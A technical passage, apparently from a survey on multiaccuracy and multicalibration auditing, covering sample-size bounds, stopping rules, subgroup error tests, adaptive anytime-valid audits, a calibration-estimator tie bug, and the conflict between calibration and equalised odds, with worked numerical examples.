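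Their remedy is differential privacy, a technique originally meant to protect personal data. The algorithm adds random noise to each sample average before using it, and the noise is chosen so that changing one person's record barely changes the probability of any result. The finished predictor therefore cannot depend much on the particular people in the sample, so its averages on the sample stay close to those in the population.

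This saves a lot of data compared with the simplest analysis, although reuse still has a price. Let α be the largest bias allowed within a group and γ the smallest group's share of the population. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the sample sizes are:

| Method | Formula | With α = γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions fixed in advance | 1/(α²γ²) | 10 thousand |
| Simplest bound for the loop | 1/(α⁶γ⁶) | 1 trillion |
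| Loop with private averages | 1/(α^5.5·γ^1.5) | 10 million |

Ye and Li report a much smaller cost for reuse. In their bound, the number of rounds B appears only inside a logarithm:

N = ( V + log(B/δ) ) / α²

up to a constant, where V is the VC dimension of the audit class. With V = 15, B = 20,000, δ = 0.05 and α = 0.02, this is about 70,000 cases, while fresh data in every round would take 900 million.

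The result requires a smooth loss, limits on the size of the residuals and of the auditor's functions, and an audit class with a finite VC dimension. The function chosen in each round must also not be too close to zero on average. This effectively sets a minimum group size, because a function that equals 1 on a tiny group and 0 elsewhere is almost zero on average. Sampling error raises the earlier limit on the normalised violation of every reachable function from α/κ to 2α/κ.

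Reusing the sample may require more data than Ye and Li's bound suggests. The conditions above restrict the audit class, but the reused sample also shapes the predictor. Haimovich and colleagues argue that counting the functions in the class is not enough when those functions take the current score as an input, because the score was itself fitted to the same data over many rounds. They also count the possible predictors, and the sample size their bound requires grows with the square of the number of rounds instead of its logarithm. Both bounds are upper limits, so the amount of data actually needed could be well below theirs. But their objection seems to apply to Ye and Li's bound too, so a separate validation set that the loop never uses is a sensible precaution.

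### Overfitting and when to stop

The early rounds correct the largest errors, which are mostly real. As these disappear, chance patterns make up a growing share of what the auditor finds, and correcting them makes the predictor less accurate on new people. Kim and colleagues expect this to happen eventually with any sufficiently flexible auditor, so the user has to limit either the audit class or the number of rounds.

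Haimovich and colleagues derive a rule for the number of rounds. Their limit on the error for new people has two parts. One is the error that remains on the training data, which shrinks as 1/√T. The other is the error from sampling, which grows roughly as T·√(p/n), where n is the number of training cases and p is the number of basic functions that the algorithm combines. The two are equal when

T = (n/p)^(1/3)

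and the error is then of the order of (p/n)^(1/6). With 100 functions and 100,000 cases, the rule gives about 10 rounds. Doubling the number of rounds takes 8 times as much data, and halving the error takes 64 times as much. (These figures leave out constants and a term for how strongly one round can amplify small differences in the scores.) Haimovich and colleagues do not claim that the exponent of 1/6 is the best possible.

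The theorem assumes cross-entropy loss, a starting predictor that was not trained on the same data, a perfect fit in every round, and functions that change smoothly with the score. The last assumption again rules out ordinary decision trees. Because of these assumptions, the rule is more useful for showing how the number of rounds should grow than for choosing a specific number.

They also ran the algorithm for 20 rounds on five public data sets, starting from a random forest and adding 100 small trees per round. They repeated this with 20 random splits into training and test data. Training error fell towards zero. Test error typically fell at first, then rose by up to about a third on the smaller data sets before levelling off. It was lowest within two rounds on the three data sets with at most 2,000 cases, and at around round six on the two with more than 20,000. That fits the idea that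 more data supports more rounds, but five data sets are too few to test the cube-root rule.

Damping the corrections by shrinking the predictions slightly in each round delayed the best stopping point to round 12 on the California Housing data and beyond round 20 on Adult, a set of census records. Damping did not reduce the lowest test error, but it made stopping a few rounds too late less harmful.

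Ye and Li found in simulations that the best stopping point depends more on the sum of the step sizes than on the number of rounds. If the best total is 10, the auditor should run for about 100 rounds with a step size of 0.1, or about 20 with a step size of 0.5. With more data, the best total was larger and the range of good totals was wider. The constant auditor tended to increase the prediction error after only a few rounds, unless it treated the four demographic groups separately.

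They compared three stopping rules: a fixed total that depends only on the sample size, three-fold cross-validation, and "patience", which stops when a monitoring set has shown no improvement for some time. Cross-validation worked well throughout. Patience did slightly worse because the monitoring set uses data that could have gone into the corrections.

### Testing whether a subgroup error is real

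The simplest way to check a subgroup the auditor has found is to measure its bias on new labelled cases. This check tests only one group, so a threshold of two standard errors is enough, however many groups the auditor searched before.

A user may also want to know whether there is any badly scored subgroup at all. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, developed a test for this. It asks whether the scores are off by more than a chosen margin t for anyone. To look for scores that are too low, it works as follows:

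1. Split the audit set in two. On the first part, train several models to predict how much too low each score is. This prediction, u(x), is the predicted residual with its sign reversed.
2. For each model, sort the cases in the second part by u(x), starting with the largest, and leave out any with a negative u(x).
3. Go down the list and keep a running total of u(x) · ( y(x) − f(x) − t ).
4. Record the highest point that any model's running total reaches.
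5. Replace the real labels with random ones that are positive with probability f(x) + t, and find the highest point again. Repeat this many times. If the real peak is higher than 95 percent of the simulated ones, conclude that a badly scored subgroup exists.

The random labels in step 5 represent the worst predictor that would still be acceptable, one whose scores are all too low by exactly t. The simulation includes every model and cut-off in the list, so it already accounts for searching over them, and no Bonferroni correction is necessary.

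Suppose the second part contains 500 people, 50 of them in G, and the classifier correctly gives everyone outside G a score of 0.2. The margin is 0.05. A mediocre residual model returns 0.4 for members of G and, wrongly, 0.1 for everyone else. The members of G come first, and each adds 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.2 − 0.05) = 0.14 on average, so the total rises to about 7. Each of the other 450 then subtracts 0.005 on average, leaving a total near 4.75. With random labels, the peak would exceed 3 only about one time in twenty, so the test detects the error easily. The peak comes around the fiftieth person, which also indicates the size of the subgroup.

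Feng and colleagues treat the turn in the running total as a change point, the place where a sequence's behaviour shifts. Some earlier tests used the total over the whole list, but the false predictions outside G dilute that total. Others divided the list into bins and examined each bin separately, so the result depends on the number of bins.

With a single split, the test's false alarm rate is at most 5 percent for any sample size. A version with cross-validation uses the data more efficiently, but its guarantee holds only for large samples and requires that the residual models stabilize as the sample grows. Adding more residual models can help a lot, and it reduces the test's power only slightly because their number affects power only through a logarithm. In simulations, random forests were poor at finding the errors of another random forest because it had already learned the patterns that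 such models can find. Kernel logistic regression, which works differently, did better.

Feng and colleagues also tried the test on records from the Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital. They trained a random forest on 250,000 patients to predict death within a year and audited it with 4,000 to 8,000 others, using a margin of 2.5 percentage points. Over 40 repetitions, the share of audits that found underestimated risks reached 100 percent, more than five times the rate of the other methods. There was little evidence of overestimated risks. Follow-up plots showed the problem in patients under 60 with predicted risks above 40 percent. A few thousand cases can be enough for the test because it establishes only that some such group exists. According to Feng and colleagues, methods guaranteed to identify the group or correct the model usually need tens or hundreds of thousands of cases.

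### Audits that choose their cases as they go

Sometimes auditors cannot get even a thousand labels, for example when an expert has to read every answer from a language model. They then often label 10 to 50 cases, choosing each one based on the results so far, and stop when they have seen enough. Ordinary significance tests are not valid for this procedure. Someone who recalculates a p-value after every case and stops as soon as it falls below 5 percent will eventually reject even a system with no faults.

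Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, replace the p-value with the winnings from a series of bets. The hypothesis under test is that the system reaches some required accuracy q in every subgroup above a minimum size. The auditor starts with a stake of 1. Before each case, the auditor picks a subgroup, draws a random case from it, and bets that the system's accuracy there is only q − s, where s is a gap chosen in advance. The stake is then multiplied by

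- (q − s)/q if the answer is right, and
- (1 − q + s)/(1 − q) if it is wrong.

If the hypothesis is true, the stake does not grow on average, however the subgroups are chosen. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, and treat a stake of 20 as significant at the 5 percent level.

For example, if q = 0.8 and s = 0.3, a right answer multiplies the stake by 0.625 and a wrong one by 2.5. In a subgroup where half the answers are wrong, 14 cases with seven mistakes bring the stake to about 23, which is enough. Zhou and colleagues report that their procedures sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations and outperformed tests with a plan fixed in advance.

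A small sample is enough only if the auditor bets on the right subgroups. Zhou and colleagues therefore test a second hypothesis at the same time, that the auditor's strategy will settle on a failing subgroup within a given budget. If they reject it, the system has passed this particular audit. Passing shows that the system is sound for every subgroup only if the strategy is certain to find a failing subgroup eventually whenever one exists.

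### The data cost of multicalibration

Multicalibration divides each group further by score, so it needs more data than multiaccuracy. With scores rounded to steps of ε, there are about 1/ε scores, and estimating an average to within ε takes about 1/ε² cases per score. This suggests about 1/ε³ cases in total. Okoroafor (2026) notes in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* that Collina and colleagues had already shown this rate to be necessary and sufficient for finite audit classes, but with an algorithm that checks every function in the class.

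An algorithm for a large class has to rely on a learner instead. Okoroafor models the learner as an ERM oracle, a procedure that takes weighted cases and returns the function in the class that fits them best. Earlier algorithms of this kind needed at least 1/ε⁷ cases. His algorithm needs about d/ε³, where d is the VC dimension of the class. An algorithm that goes through the whole class takes more computing time but needs only 1/ε³ + d/ε² cases. With ε = 0.05 and d = 100, leaving out constants and logarithms, Okoroafor's algorithm needs 800,000 cases and the full search needs 48,000. He proves that, over a wide range of d, no algorithm that makes a reasonable number of oracle calls can avoid this difference.

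Okoroafor also considers a regulator who wants to measure the multicalibration error of somebody else's predictor. For each function h, this error adds up the absolute violations at every score, and the largest total over all h is the result. The absolute values make this hard to compute because, for the same h, the predictor may be too high at one score and too low at another. If the sign of the violation at each score is fixed, one oracle call finds the worst function, but a predictor with 20 different scores has 2²⁰ sign patterns, or about a million. Okoroafor proves that there is no general shortcut, even for a rough estimate, unless a widely believed conjecture about hard problems is false. This holds even for some classes where the oracle runs very quickly.

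For such classes, learning a good predictor is easier than measuring how bad a given one is. The learner can work towards a predictor whose errors it has kept under control, while the regulator must assess whatever predictor it is given. The regulator needs at most about 1/ε³ + d/ε² cases, so data is not the obstacle.

The regulator can still reduce the number of oracle calls in two ways. With fewer than 80 calls, it can estimate the error of the 20-score predictor to within a factor of about 4.5, plus a small sampling error. It can also measure a stricter quantity, swap multicalibration error, which lets h differ from one score to the next. Each score is then a separate problem, so 40 calls are enough, but the stricter measure needs more data because the auditor fits a separate function at every score.

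### Choosing what to measure

An auditor also has to choose a single number to summarise errors across many groups. *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, by Derhake, Devic and colleagues, compares two natural choices. To find the worst-group error, the auditor measures how much the scores in each group would have to change to be calibrated there, multiplies this by the group's share of the population, and takes the largest result. The distance to multicalibration is how much the scores would have to change to be calibrated in all the groups at once.

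Their example has three equally common types of people and two overlapping groups. The first group contains types 1 and 2, and the second contains types 2 and 3. The classifier gives everyone a score of 0.5, but the true rates for types 1, 2 and 3 are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 + a.

If a is exactly zero, the average rate in both groups is 0.5, so the predictor is perfectly multicalibrated and its distance is zero. If a is slightly above zero, the second group's average is a little over 0.5. A constant score for that group would have to rise slightly, but type 2 also belongs to the first group, where a constant score has to stay at 0.5. The only scores calibrated in both groups are then the true rates, which are at least 0.3 away for every type, so the distance jumps from 0 to 0.3. No finite sample can rule out a tiny positive a, so no amount of data is enough to measure this distance reliably.

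The worst-group error in the example is only a/3, and it changes smoothly, so an auditor can estimate it from a sample. But fixing the predictor may require a large change even when this error is small. Similarly, for multiaccuracy, Derhake and colleagues construct cases in which reducing a small worst-group bias to a sixth of its size requires a change to the scores that grows exponentially with the number of groups.

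They solve this by also requiring calibration on the intersections of groups. In the example, type 2 then counts as a group, and its score of 0.5 is clearly wrong whether or not a is zero. The distance to this stricter standard changes smoothly, so a finite sample can measure it. But k groups can have up to about 2^k intersections, and in the worst case most of them never appear in a sample of reasonable size. The measure is therefore practical for a handful of groups, but not for the groups defined by all small decision trees.

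### A subgroup gap that came from the estimator

Even with enough data and a suitable measure, an error in the calculation can create a false gap between subgroups. In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) studied programs that estimate the probability that an image is fake. A preliminary version reported significant differences in calibration between demographic groups, but Biswas later traced them to the way the code handled tied scores.

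The code used a common estimator of calibration error. It sorts the cases by score, cuts the list into bins of equal size, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of positive labels. Cases with the same score stayed in their original order, and the data files listed the cases by label. So when many cases were tied, one bin could contain only real images and the next only fakes.

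Suppose half of the images are fake and every image scores 0.5. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but the estimator's bins contain either no fakes or only fakes, so the estimated error is 0.5, the largest possible for a constant score of 0.5. In general, if a share p of the images is fake and every image scores p, the false error is 2p(1 − p).

The fault made the estimator exaggerate the error most in groups where the detector was weakest. Biswas had recalibrated the scores with isotonic regression, which replaces them with a series of steps. When a detector can barely tell real images from fakes, the steps merge into almost one value and nearly all the cases are tied. With a corrected estimator, the confidence interval for every subgroup gap included zero. The test covered only 70 people, so small real gaps could still exist. Multicalibration algorithms that round scores to a fixed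 list of values also produce many ties. Shuffling the cases before sorting them is an easy way to check for the same fault.

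## What a passed audit guarantees

If a classifier passes a reliable audit, its bias on a group is at most α/γ, where γ is the group's share of the population. But it can still misclassify many members of a group on which its bias is small. The corrected predictor in the worked example passed at a tolerance of 0.02 and still misclassified 60 percent of group G.

### When low bias implies low error

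Kim and colleagues prove that low bias does limit the error rate if the labels within the group follow a simple enough pattern. Let S be a group with a share of at least γ. Define a target function t that equals −1 for positive members of S, +1 for negative members and 0 for everyone outside S. Suppose some function c in the audit class differs from t by at most τ (the Greek letter tau) on average over the population. If the predictor is multiaccurate with tolerance α, then

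er(S) ≤ 2(α + τ)/γ

The proof starts from the product t(x)·(f(x) − y(x)), which for every member of S is the distance between the score and the label. This distance is at least ½ for a misclassified member, so the average of the product over the population is at least γ·er(S)/2. Residuals are at most 1 in size, so replacing t with c changes this average by at most τ. Multiaccuracy means that the average with c is at most α. This gives the bound γ·er(S)/2 ≤ α + τ.

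It is easier to interpret τ as an error rate. Suppose c is a classification rule for the group, with values of −1 and +1 inside S and 0 outside, and it gets a share e of the members wrong. Each mistake puts c at a distance of 2 from t, so for a group with a share of exactly γ, τ = 2eγ and the bound becomes

er(S) ≤ 2α/γ + 4e

If a group makes up a tenth of the population (γ = 0.1), the tolerance α is 0.001, and some rule is wrong for 1 percent of the group's members, then the classifier's error rate in the group is at most 2 + 4 = 6 percent. This bound holds even if nobody knows the rule, as long as the audit class contains it. At a tolerance of 0.02, though, the term 2α/γ alone is 40 percent.

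Kim and colleagues treat the label as a function of the input, so two people with identical features always have the same label. This assumption is reasonable for the gender of a person in a clear photograph, but not for loan repayment. No feature separates the 60 percent of G who are positive from the other 40 percent, so the best rule for G is wrong 40 percent of the time and the bound on the error rate exceeds 160 percent. The bound is useless whenever the best rule is wrong for at least a quarter of the group. For outcomes that depend heavily on luck, a passed audit therefore limits the bias but does little to limit the error rate.

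### Groups the predictor already served well

A correction for one group also changes the scores of people who belong to other groups. Kim and colleagues limit the possible damage with a result they call "do no harm". Let S be a group with a share of at least γ, and suppose the auditor checks S for scores that are too high and for scores that are too low. For any β above zero, if α ≤ βγ, then

er(S) after the corrections ≤ 3 · er(S) before + 4β

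The proof relies on the separate audits of cases that the original predictor classified as positive and as negative. Among the members of S that it classified as positive, a share e are truly negative, and these are its mistakes. The final predictor may repeat all of them and may also misclassify some of the truly positive members, whose scores must then be at least ½ too low. The audit would detect these low scores unless scores that are too high offset them. Only the truly negative members can have scores that are too high, by at most 1 each, so they can offset new mistakes on at most a share 2e of the members. The final error rate among these members is therefore at most 3e, plus an allowance for the tolerance. The same argument works for the members originally classified as negative, and the two allowances add up to 4β.

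Auditing only the whole group can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose half of a group is positive and the original predictor classifies everyone in it correctly. If the corrected predictor gave every member a score of 0.5, the bias on the group would be zero, but half of the classifications would now be wrong. Separate audits would show a bias of −0.5 for the positive members and +0.5 for the negative members.

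The number of mistakes in a group can triple even though the group passes the audit, so the factor of 3 is attainable. Take 100 members whom the original predictor classified as positive, 4 of them wrongly. Suppose the final predictor gives a score of 1 to those 4 and to 88 of the others, and a score of 0.5, which counts as negative, to the remaining 8. The residuals sum to 4 − 4 = 0, so the group passes, but with 12 mistakes instead of 4. An auditor that could pick out the 8 would detect the problem, but the theorem assumes only that the auditor checks the group as a whole.

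Kim and colleagues call their bound very pessimistic and expect no increase in error in practice, since each correction lowers the average loss on the cases it changes. But the average loss can fall while one subgroup does worse, and the error rate for men did rise in their tests on faces.

Keeping the allowance small takes many rounds and a lot of labelled data. Holding 4β to 4 percentage points requires β = 0.01, which for a group that makes up a tenth of the population requires α = 0.001. With a starting loss of 0.5, the bound on the number of rounds is then 16 × 0.5/0.001², or 8 million. By the Hoeffding bound, a single audit of all 3.7 million combinations of four features would take about 38 million labelled cases. Anyone worried about one particular group needs far less data to compare its error rate before and after the corrections. With 500 held-out members and an error rate of 5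 percent, the standard error is about 1 percentage point.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove a related result for multicalibration. For any starting predictor, there is a multicalibrated one whose mean squared distance from the true probabilities exceeds the starting predictor's by less than 6α. The bound applies to the population as a whole, so accuracy could still fall in a small group.

### Errors that cancel within a group

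Suppose half of a group scores 0.2 and 60 percent of that half are positive, while the other half scores 0.6 and only 20 percent are positive. The group's average score and positive rate are both 0.4, so the bias is zero and the predictor is multiaccurate for this group at any tolerance. But the half with the lower positive rate has the higher score. A lender who approved everyone above 0.5 would accept that half, reject the other, and be wrong about 70 percent of the group.

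Multicalibration catches this because it checks each score within the group separately. Among members who score 0.2 the bias is −0.4, and among those who score 0.6 it is +0.4. Correcting both biases swaps the two scores, and the error rate falls to 30 percent.

As with the borrowers who scored 0.4, calibration over the whole population can hide the problem. The following table describes 1,000 people, 100 of whom belong to the group:

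| Score | Group members | Positive | Other people | Positive | Positive rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 30 | 450 | 70 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 50 | 10 | 450 | 290 | 60% |

This predictor is perfectly calibrated overall and has no bias on the group or on everyone else. It fails only a test of calibration within the group.

Unlike the earlier example with scores of 0.15 and 0.45, this predictor would fail Multiaccuracy Boost's audit at any tolerance below 0.02. Its two scores are on different sides of 0.5, so each half of the group produces a violation of 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02.

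### How weak multiaccuracy is by itself

The lender's predictor in that example was better than guessing for most people, but Casacuberta and colleagues construct a perfectly multiaccurate predictor that is no better than a coin flip for the population as a whole.

In their example, everyone has three yes-or-no features, A, B and C, each decided by a fair coin flip. The label is positive if at least two of the three are "yes". The auditor may use any function of A and B but has no access to C. The predictor applies the same rule as the label but with C reversed, and gives a score of 1 for positive and 0 for negative.

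If A and B agree, they determine the majority and the predictor is right. If they disagree, C determines it and the predictor is always wrong, so it misclassifies half of the population. The auditor finds nothing, because among people for whom A and B disagree, half have a residual of +1 and half have −1, and only C distinguishes them. But the audit class contains the rule "positive if A is yes", which is right 75 percent of the time and so has a correlation of ½ with the labels. Remapping the predictor's scores does not improve its accuracy, since exactly half of the people with each score are positive.

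The example depends on a feature that the auditor lacks, but Casacuberta and colleagues show that the problem is much more general. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some functions are easy to compute, yet no function in a typical audit class can distinguish their outputs from coin flips. Such a function can serve as C.

A correlation of ½ turns out to be the threshold. If the best function in the audit class has a correlation of a with the labels, then the scores of a multiaccurate predictor, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, have a correlation of at least

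2a − 1

less twice the tolerance. This is above zero only if a is more than ½. In terms of error rates, suppose the best rule in the class is wrong for a share e of people, and someone classifies each person at random, using the score as the probability of a positive classification. The error rate is then at most 2e plus the tolerance. A rule with 10 percent errors guarantees an error rate of about 20 percent, while a rule with 25 percent errors guarantees only 50 percent. Rounding the scores instead of drawing at random can double the error again, which agrees with the 4e in the bound of Kim and colleagues.

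### What overall calibration adds

A predictor has calibrated multiaccuracy if it is multiaccurate and also calibrated over the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that this is enough to compete with the best function in the audit class. If both conditions hold with tolerance α, the rounded scores have a correlation with the labels of at least

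a − 4α

so their error rate is at most 2α above that of the best rule. With α = 0.01 and a rule that is wrong 25 percent of the time, the predictor is wrong at most 27 percent of the time.

In the proof, calibration ensures that the predictor does well if its scores are far from 0.5, since rounding a score of 0.8 gives the right answer 80 percent of the time. But a calibrated predictor can still be useless. If half of the population is positive, giving everyone a score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. Multiaccuracy rules this out if some function in the class is correlated with the labels, because that function is also correlated with the residuals of a constant score. The scores must therefore move far enough from 0.5 to account for that correlation.

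The example with three features shows how the two conditions work together. Recalibration replaces both scores, 0 and 1, with the true positive rate of 0.5. The auditor can now see that scores are 0.25 too low for people with A and 0.25 too high for people without A, a violation of 0.25. If the loop continues until the auditor finds nothing more, people with both A and B score 1, people with neither score 0, and everyone else scores 0.5. The error rate is then 25 percent, the lowest possible for any rule based on A and B.

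This guarantee does not hold for individual groups. The predictor for the 1,000 people in the table has calibrated multiaccuracy, and its overall error rate is 30 percent, compared with 40 percent for the best rule based on group membership alone. But its error rate within the group is 70 percent.

### The cost of adding calibration

*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) gives a simple algorithm for calibrated multiaccuracy that alternates between correcting the scores for multiaccuracy and recalibrating them. Recalibration replaces each score with the positive rate among people with that score. This can't increase the mean squared error, so it never undoes the progress of earlier rounds.

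Calibrated multiaccuracy needs about as many calls to the weak agnostic learner as multiaccuracy does. Casacuberta and colleagues put the number on the order of 1/b², where b is the correlation the learner guarantees, compared with 1/(α²b⁴) for multicalibration. If α and b are both 0.1, that is 100 calls rather than a million, ignoring constants. They add that standard regression and calibration software can achieve calibrated multiaccuracy, while multicalibration needs special tools.

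Calibration adds more to the data an audit needs than to the computation. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) points out that calibration alone takes only about 1/ε² cases for an error of ε, because one can estimate the overall positive rate and give everyone that score. Combining calibration with multiaccuracy takes more data, but *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives the first proof that it takes less than multicalibration. In the table, k is the logarithm of the number of functions in the audit class, about 15 for the 3.7 million combinations of four features. The figures leave out constants and other logarithmic factors.

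| Requirement | Cases needed | With ε = 0.01 and k = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration alone | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Multiaccuracy alone | k/ε² | 150,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomised scores | k/ε² + 1/ε^(5/2) | 250,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed scores | k/ε² + k^(1/3)/ε^(8/3) | 680,000 |
| Multicalibration | k/ε² + 1/ε³ | 1,150,000 |

Randomised scores help because they reduce the error from rounding. Calibration is a condition on each score value, so the algorithm of Lu and colleagues restricts the scores to about m values. With n cases, the error from learning grows as √(m/n), so m cannot be too large. Rounding every score to the nearest allowed value adds an error of about 1/m. If the algorithm instead picks one of the two neighbouring values at random, with probabilities that keep the average unchanged, multiaccuracy is unaffected. With a suitable choice of values, this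 also reduces the added calibration error to about 1/m².

If scores are randomized, two identical applicants can get different ones, which a lender might find hard to defend. Fixed scores avoid this but need more data, and a direct implementation of the method that Lu and colleagues analyse can take exponential time. Adding calibration takes few extra calls to the learner, but in this example it needs 1.7 to 4.5 times as much data.

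### Unequal false positive rates

All of these guarantees compare a group's scores with the group's own outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, some people instead see fairness as comparative, a matter of how an algorithm treats one group relative to another. The best-known comparative standard, equalised odds, requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups, and a passed audit guarantees neither.

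The disagreement became prominent with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica cited differences between groups in the program's false positive and false negative rates as evidence of unfairness. The program's makers replied that its scores were calibrated. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) explains that both findings can be true, because a calibrated tool generally has unequal error rates when the groups reoffend at different rates.

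Multiaccuracy is already enough to create this conflict. Suppose that in two groups, positive people have the same average score, p₁, and negative people have the same average score, p₀. If a share μ of a group is positive, its average score is μ·p₁ + (1 − μ)·p₀. The average scores of the two groups therefore differ by

(μ_A − μ_B) · (p₁ − p₀)

If the predictor has no bias on either group, the two groups' average scores must differ by exactly μ_A − μ_B, the difference between their positive rates. If those rates are unequal, p₁ − p₀ must be 1, so only a perfect predictor, which scores every positive person 1 and every negative person 0, can satisfy both requirements.

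In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove a similar conflict between equalised odds and base rate tracking, a condition strictly weaker than calibration. Base rate tracking requires the difference in average scores between groups to equal the difference in their positive rates. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose another way to weaken calibration, called Spanning, which is compatible with equalised odds outside trivial cases.

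A tolerance also weakens the guarantee. If the positive rates are 20 points apart and the predictor is allowed a bias of up to 5 points on each group, p₁ − p₀ can be as low as 0.5.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a weather forecast to argue that unequal error rates can be acceptable. A year in advance, a forecaster predicts an 80 percent chance of rain for each of ten days in city A and a 20 percent chance for each of ten days in city B. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B, so the forecasts were as good as anyone could ask. But if we round each forecast to "rain" or "no rain", both dry days in A are false alarms, while none of the eight dry days in B is. The mayor of A could complain that the forecast drove tourists away on days just as sunny as those in B.

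They reply that nobody could have told the dry days in A from the wet ones a year ahead. A forecaster could treat the dry days in both cities alike only by giving both cities the same forecast, such as 50 percent, which would be wrong for both. The dry days in A are a group that people can identify only afterwards, like borrowers who default despite a good score.

*Fairness in machine learning* similarly argues, on philosophical grounds, that equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair procedure.

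Requiring parity in many subgroups can make predictions less fair. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider a minority whose strongest students apply to study engineering, while the strongest students in the general population apply to study business. Accurate predictions of success could be balanced between the two populations overall, but requiring balance among engineering and business applicants separately would be unfair to qualified applicants from both populations.

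### The case for parity

The rain argument assumes that the forecaster could not tell the days apart and that nobody is responsible for the weather, but we can't safely assume the equivalent of either in lending.

Suppose a lender has detailed records on most applicants. Half of them score 0.9, half score 0.1, and both scores are calibrated. The lender turns down only 10 percent of those in this group who would repay. It has almost no useful information about the remaining minority, 45 percent of whom would repay, so it gives them all a score of 0.45 and turns them all down, including everyone who would have repaid. The predictor still passes a multicalibration audit, because its scores are accurate on average for every group that the features can identify. Requiring equal false negative rates would shift the burden to the lender, which would have to collect better data or take more risk.

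Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration may offer a group no meaningful protection if the group has received few loans in the past, or if the recorded features cannot identify its qualified members.

Parity can also serve as a remedy for past injustice. A group may have lower salaries because of historical discrimination, and accurate scores carry that disadvantage into new decisions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues write that a supporter of parity could answer "yes, and purposely so!" to the objection that equal error rates conflict with the true probabilities. They regard such corrective measures as important in many settings, and suggest studying the effect of applying them to a multicalibrated predictor. For example, a lender could keep accurate scores but use a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group. Others could then inspect the size of the adjustment, which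 they could not do if the lender had altered the scores instead.

Some philosophers also question whether calibration deserves its special status. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen responds to defenders of COMPAS who treat calibration as the only test of fairness. He argues that we don't consider a lack of calibration unfair bias in ordinary decisions such as hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

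*Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) concludes that fairness may require calibration between groups in one context and not in another. The same goes for equal error rates, so an argument from a single example does not generalise. This seems right for the examples here. Lowering accurate estimates of the risk of Tay-Sachs disease would help nobody, but that does not mean a lender should leave a disadvantage in place because its scores predict it accurately.

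## Errors the auditor cannot see

A passed audit covers only the groups that the auditor can find with its features and labels. The auditor can miss an error because the audit set is small or because errors cancel within a group, but some errors stay hidden no matter how many cases the audit set contains.

### An audit class that is too simple

Suppose two yes-or-no features, A and B, divide the population into four equal cells. The predictor gives everyone a score of 0.5, but the positive rates differ:

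| A | B | Score | Positive rate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| No | Yes | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Yes | No | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 |

A linear auditor returns a function h = w₀ + w₁·A + w₂·B, where each feature counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its violation is

¼ · [ 0.2·w₀ − 0.2·(w₀ + w₂) − 0.2·(w₀ + w₁) + 0.2·(w₀ + w₁ + w₂) ] = 0

whatever the weights. The predictor passes at any tolerance, although it is 20 points off in every cell. A function that equals +1 in the first and last cells and −1 in the other two would have a violation of 0.2.

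As in the earlier race-and-gender example, the usual tree-growing algorithm does not reduce the squared error with its first split, whether it splits on A or B. The second split would reduce the error by 0.2² = 0.04, but an algorithm that stops when a split brings no reduction never makes the second one.

If the algorithm has to keep splitting anyway, chance patterns in the data determine the first split. With 48 other features that are unrelated to the errors, a tree of depth five splits on both A and B for only about 16 percent of people, even with plenty of data. Checking all 1,225 pairs of features would solve this example with little computation, but it would miss a similar pattern in three features.

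An auditor is also likely to miss errors if it is the same kind of model as the predictor, as with the linear models and random forests described earlier. Ye and Li point out that a linear predictor's residuals can be uncorrelated with every feature even when the real groups are nonlinear or depend on a combination of traits.

*Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) connects the four-cell pattern to an American court case, *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five Black women sued over the company's seniority system. The evidence showed no discrimination against women in general, but the system disadvantaged Black women hired after 1970. The court would not let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of Black women specifically, and the judge worried that protected classes would proliferate. Software often has a similar limit. *Towards Provably Fair Machine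 Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2026) reports that implementations seldom consider more than two or three protected variables.

### A search that is too hard

A richer audit class could catch these errors, but it gives the auditor more groups to search. With 60 yes-or-no attributes there are 2⁶⁰ groups, or about 10¹⁸, and checking a billion per second would take 36 years. Data is not the obstacle, since the number of cases needed to measure every group grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, as Kearns and colleagues note. With 60 attributes, measuring every group to within 0.02 takes about 150,000 cases, leaving out constants.

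They also asked whether a cleverer method could avoid checking the groups one by one, and answered by proving that auditing is equivalent to weak agnostic learning. The argument is easiest to follow for statistical parity, which requires a classifier to give the positive label at the same rate in every group. Suppose a lender accepts exactly half of all applicants, and one group's acceptance rate is higher. Someone who knows only who belongs to the group can guess the lender's decisions by predicting "accepted" for members and "rejected" for everyone else. The share of correct guesses is

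½ + 2 · (group's share of the population) · (gap between its acceptance rate and ½)

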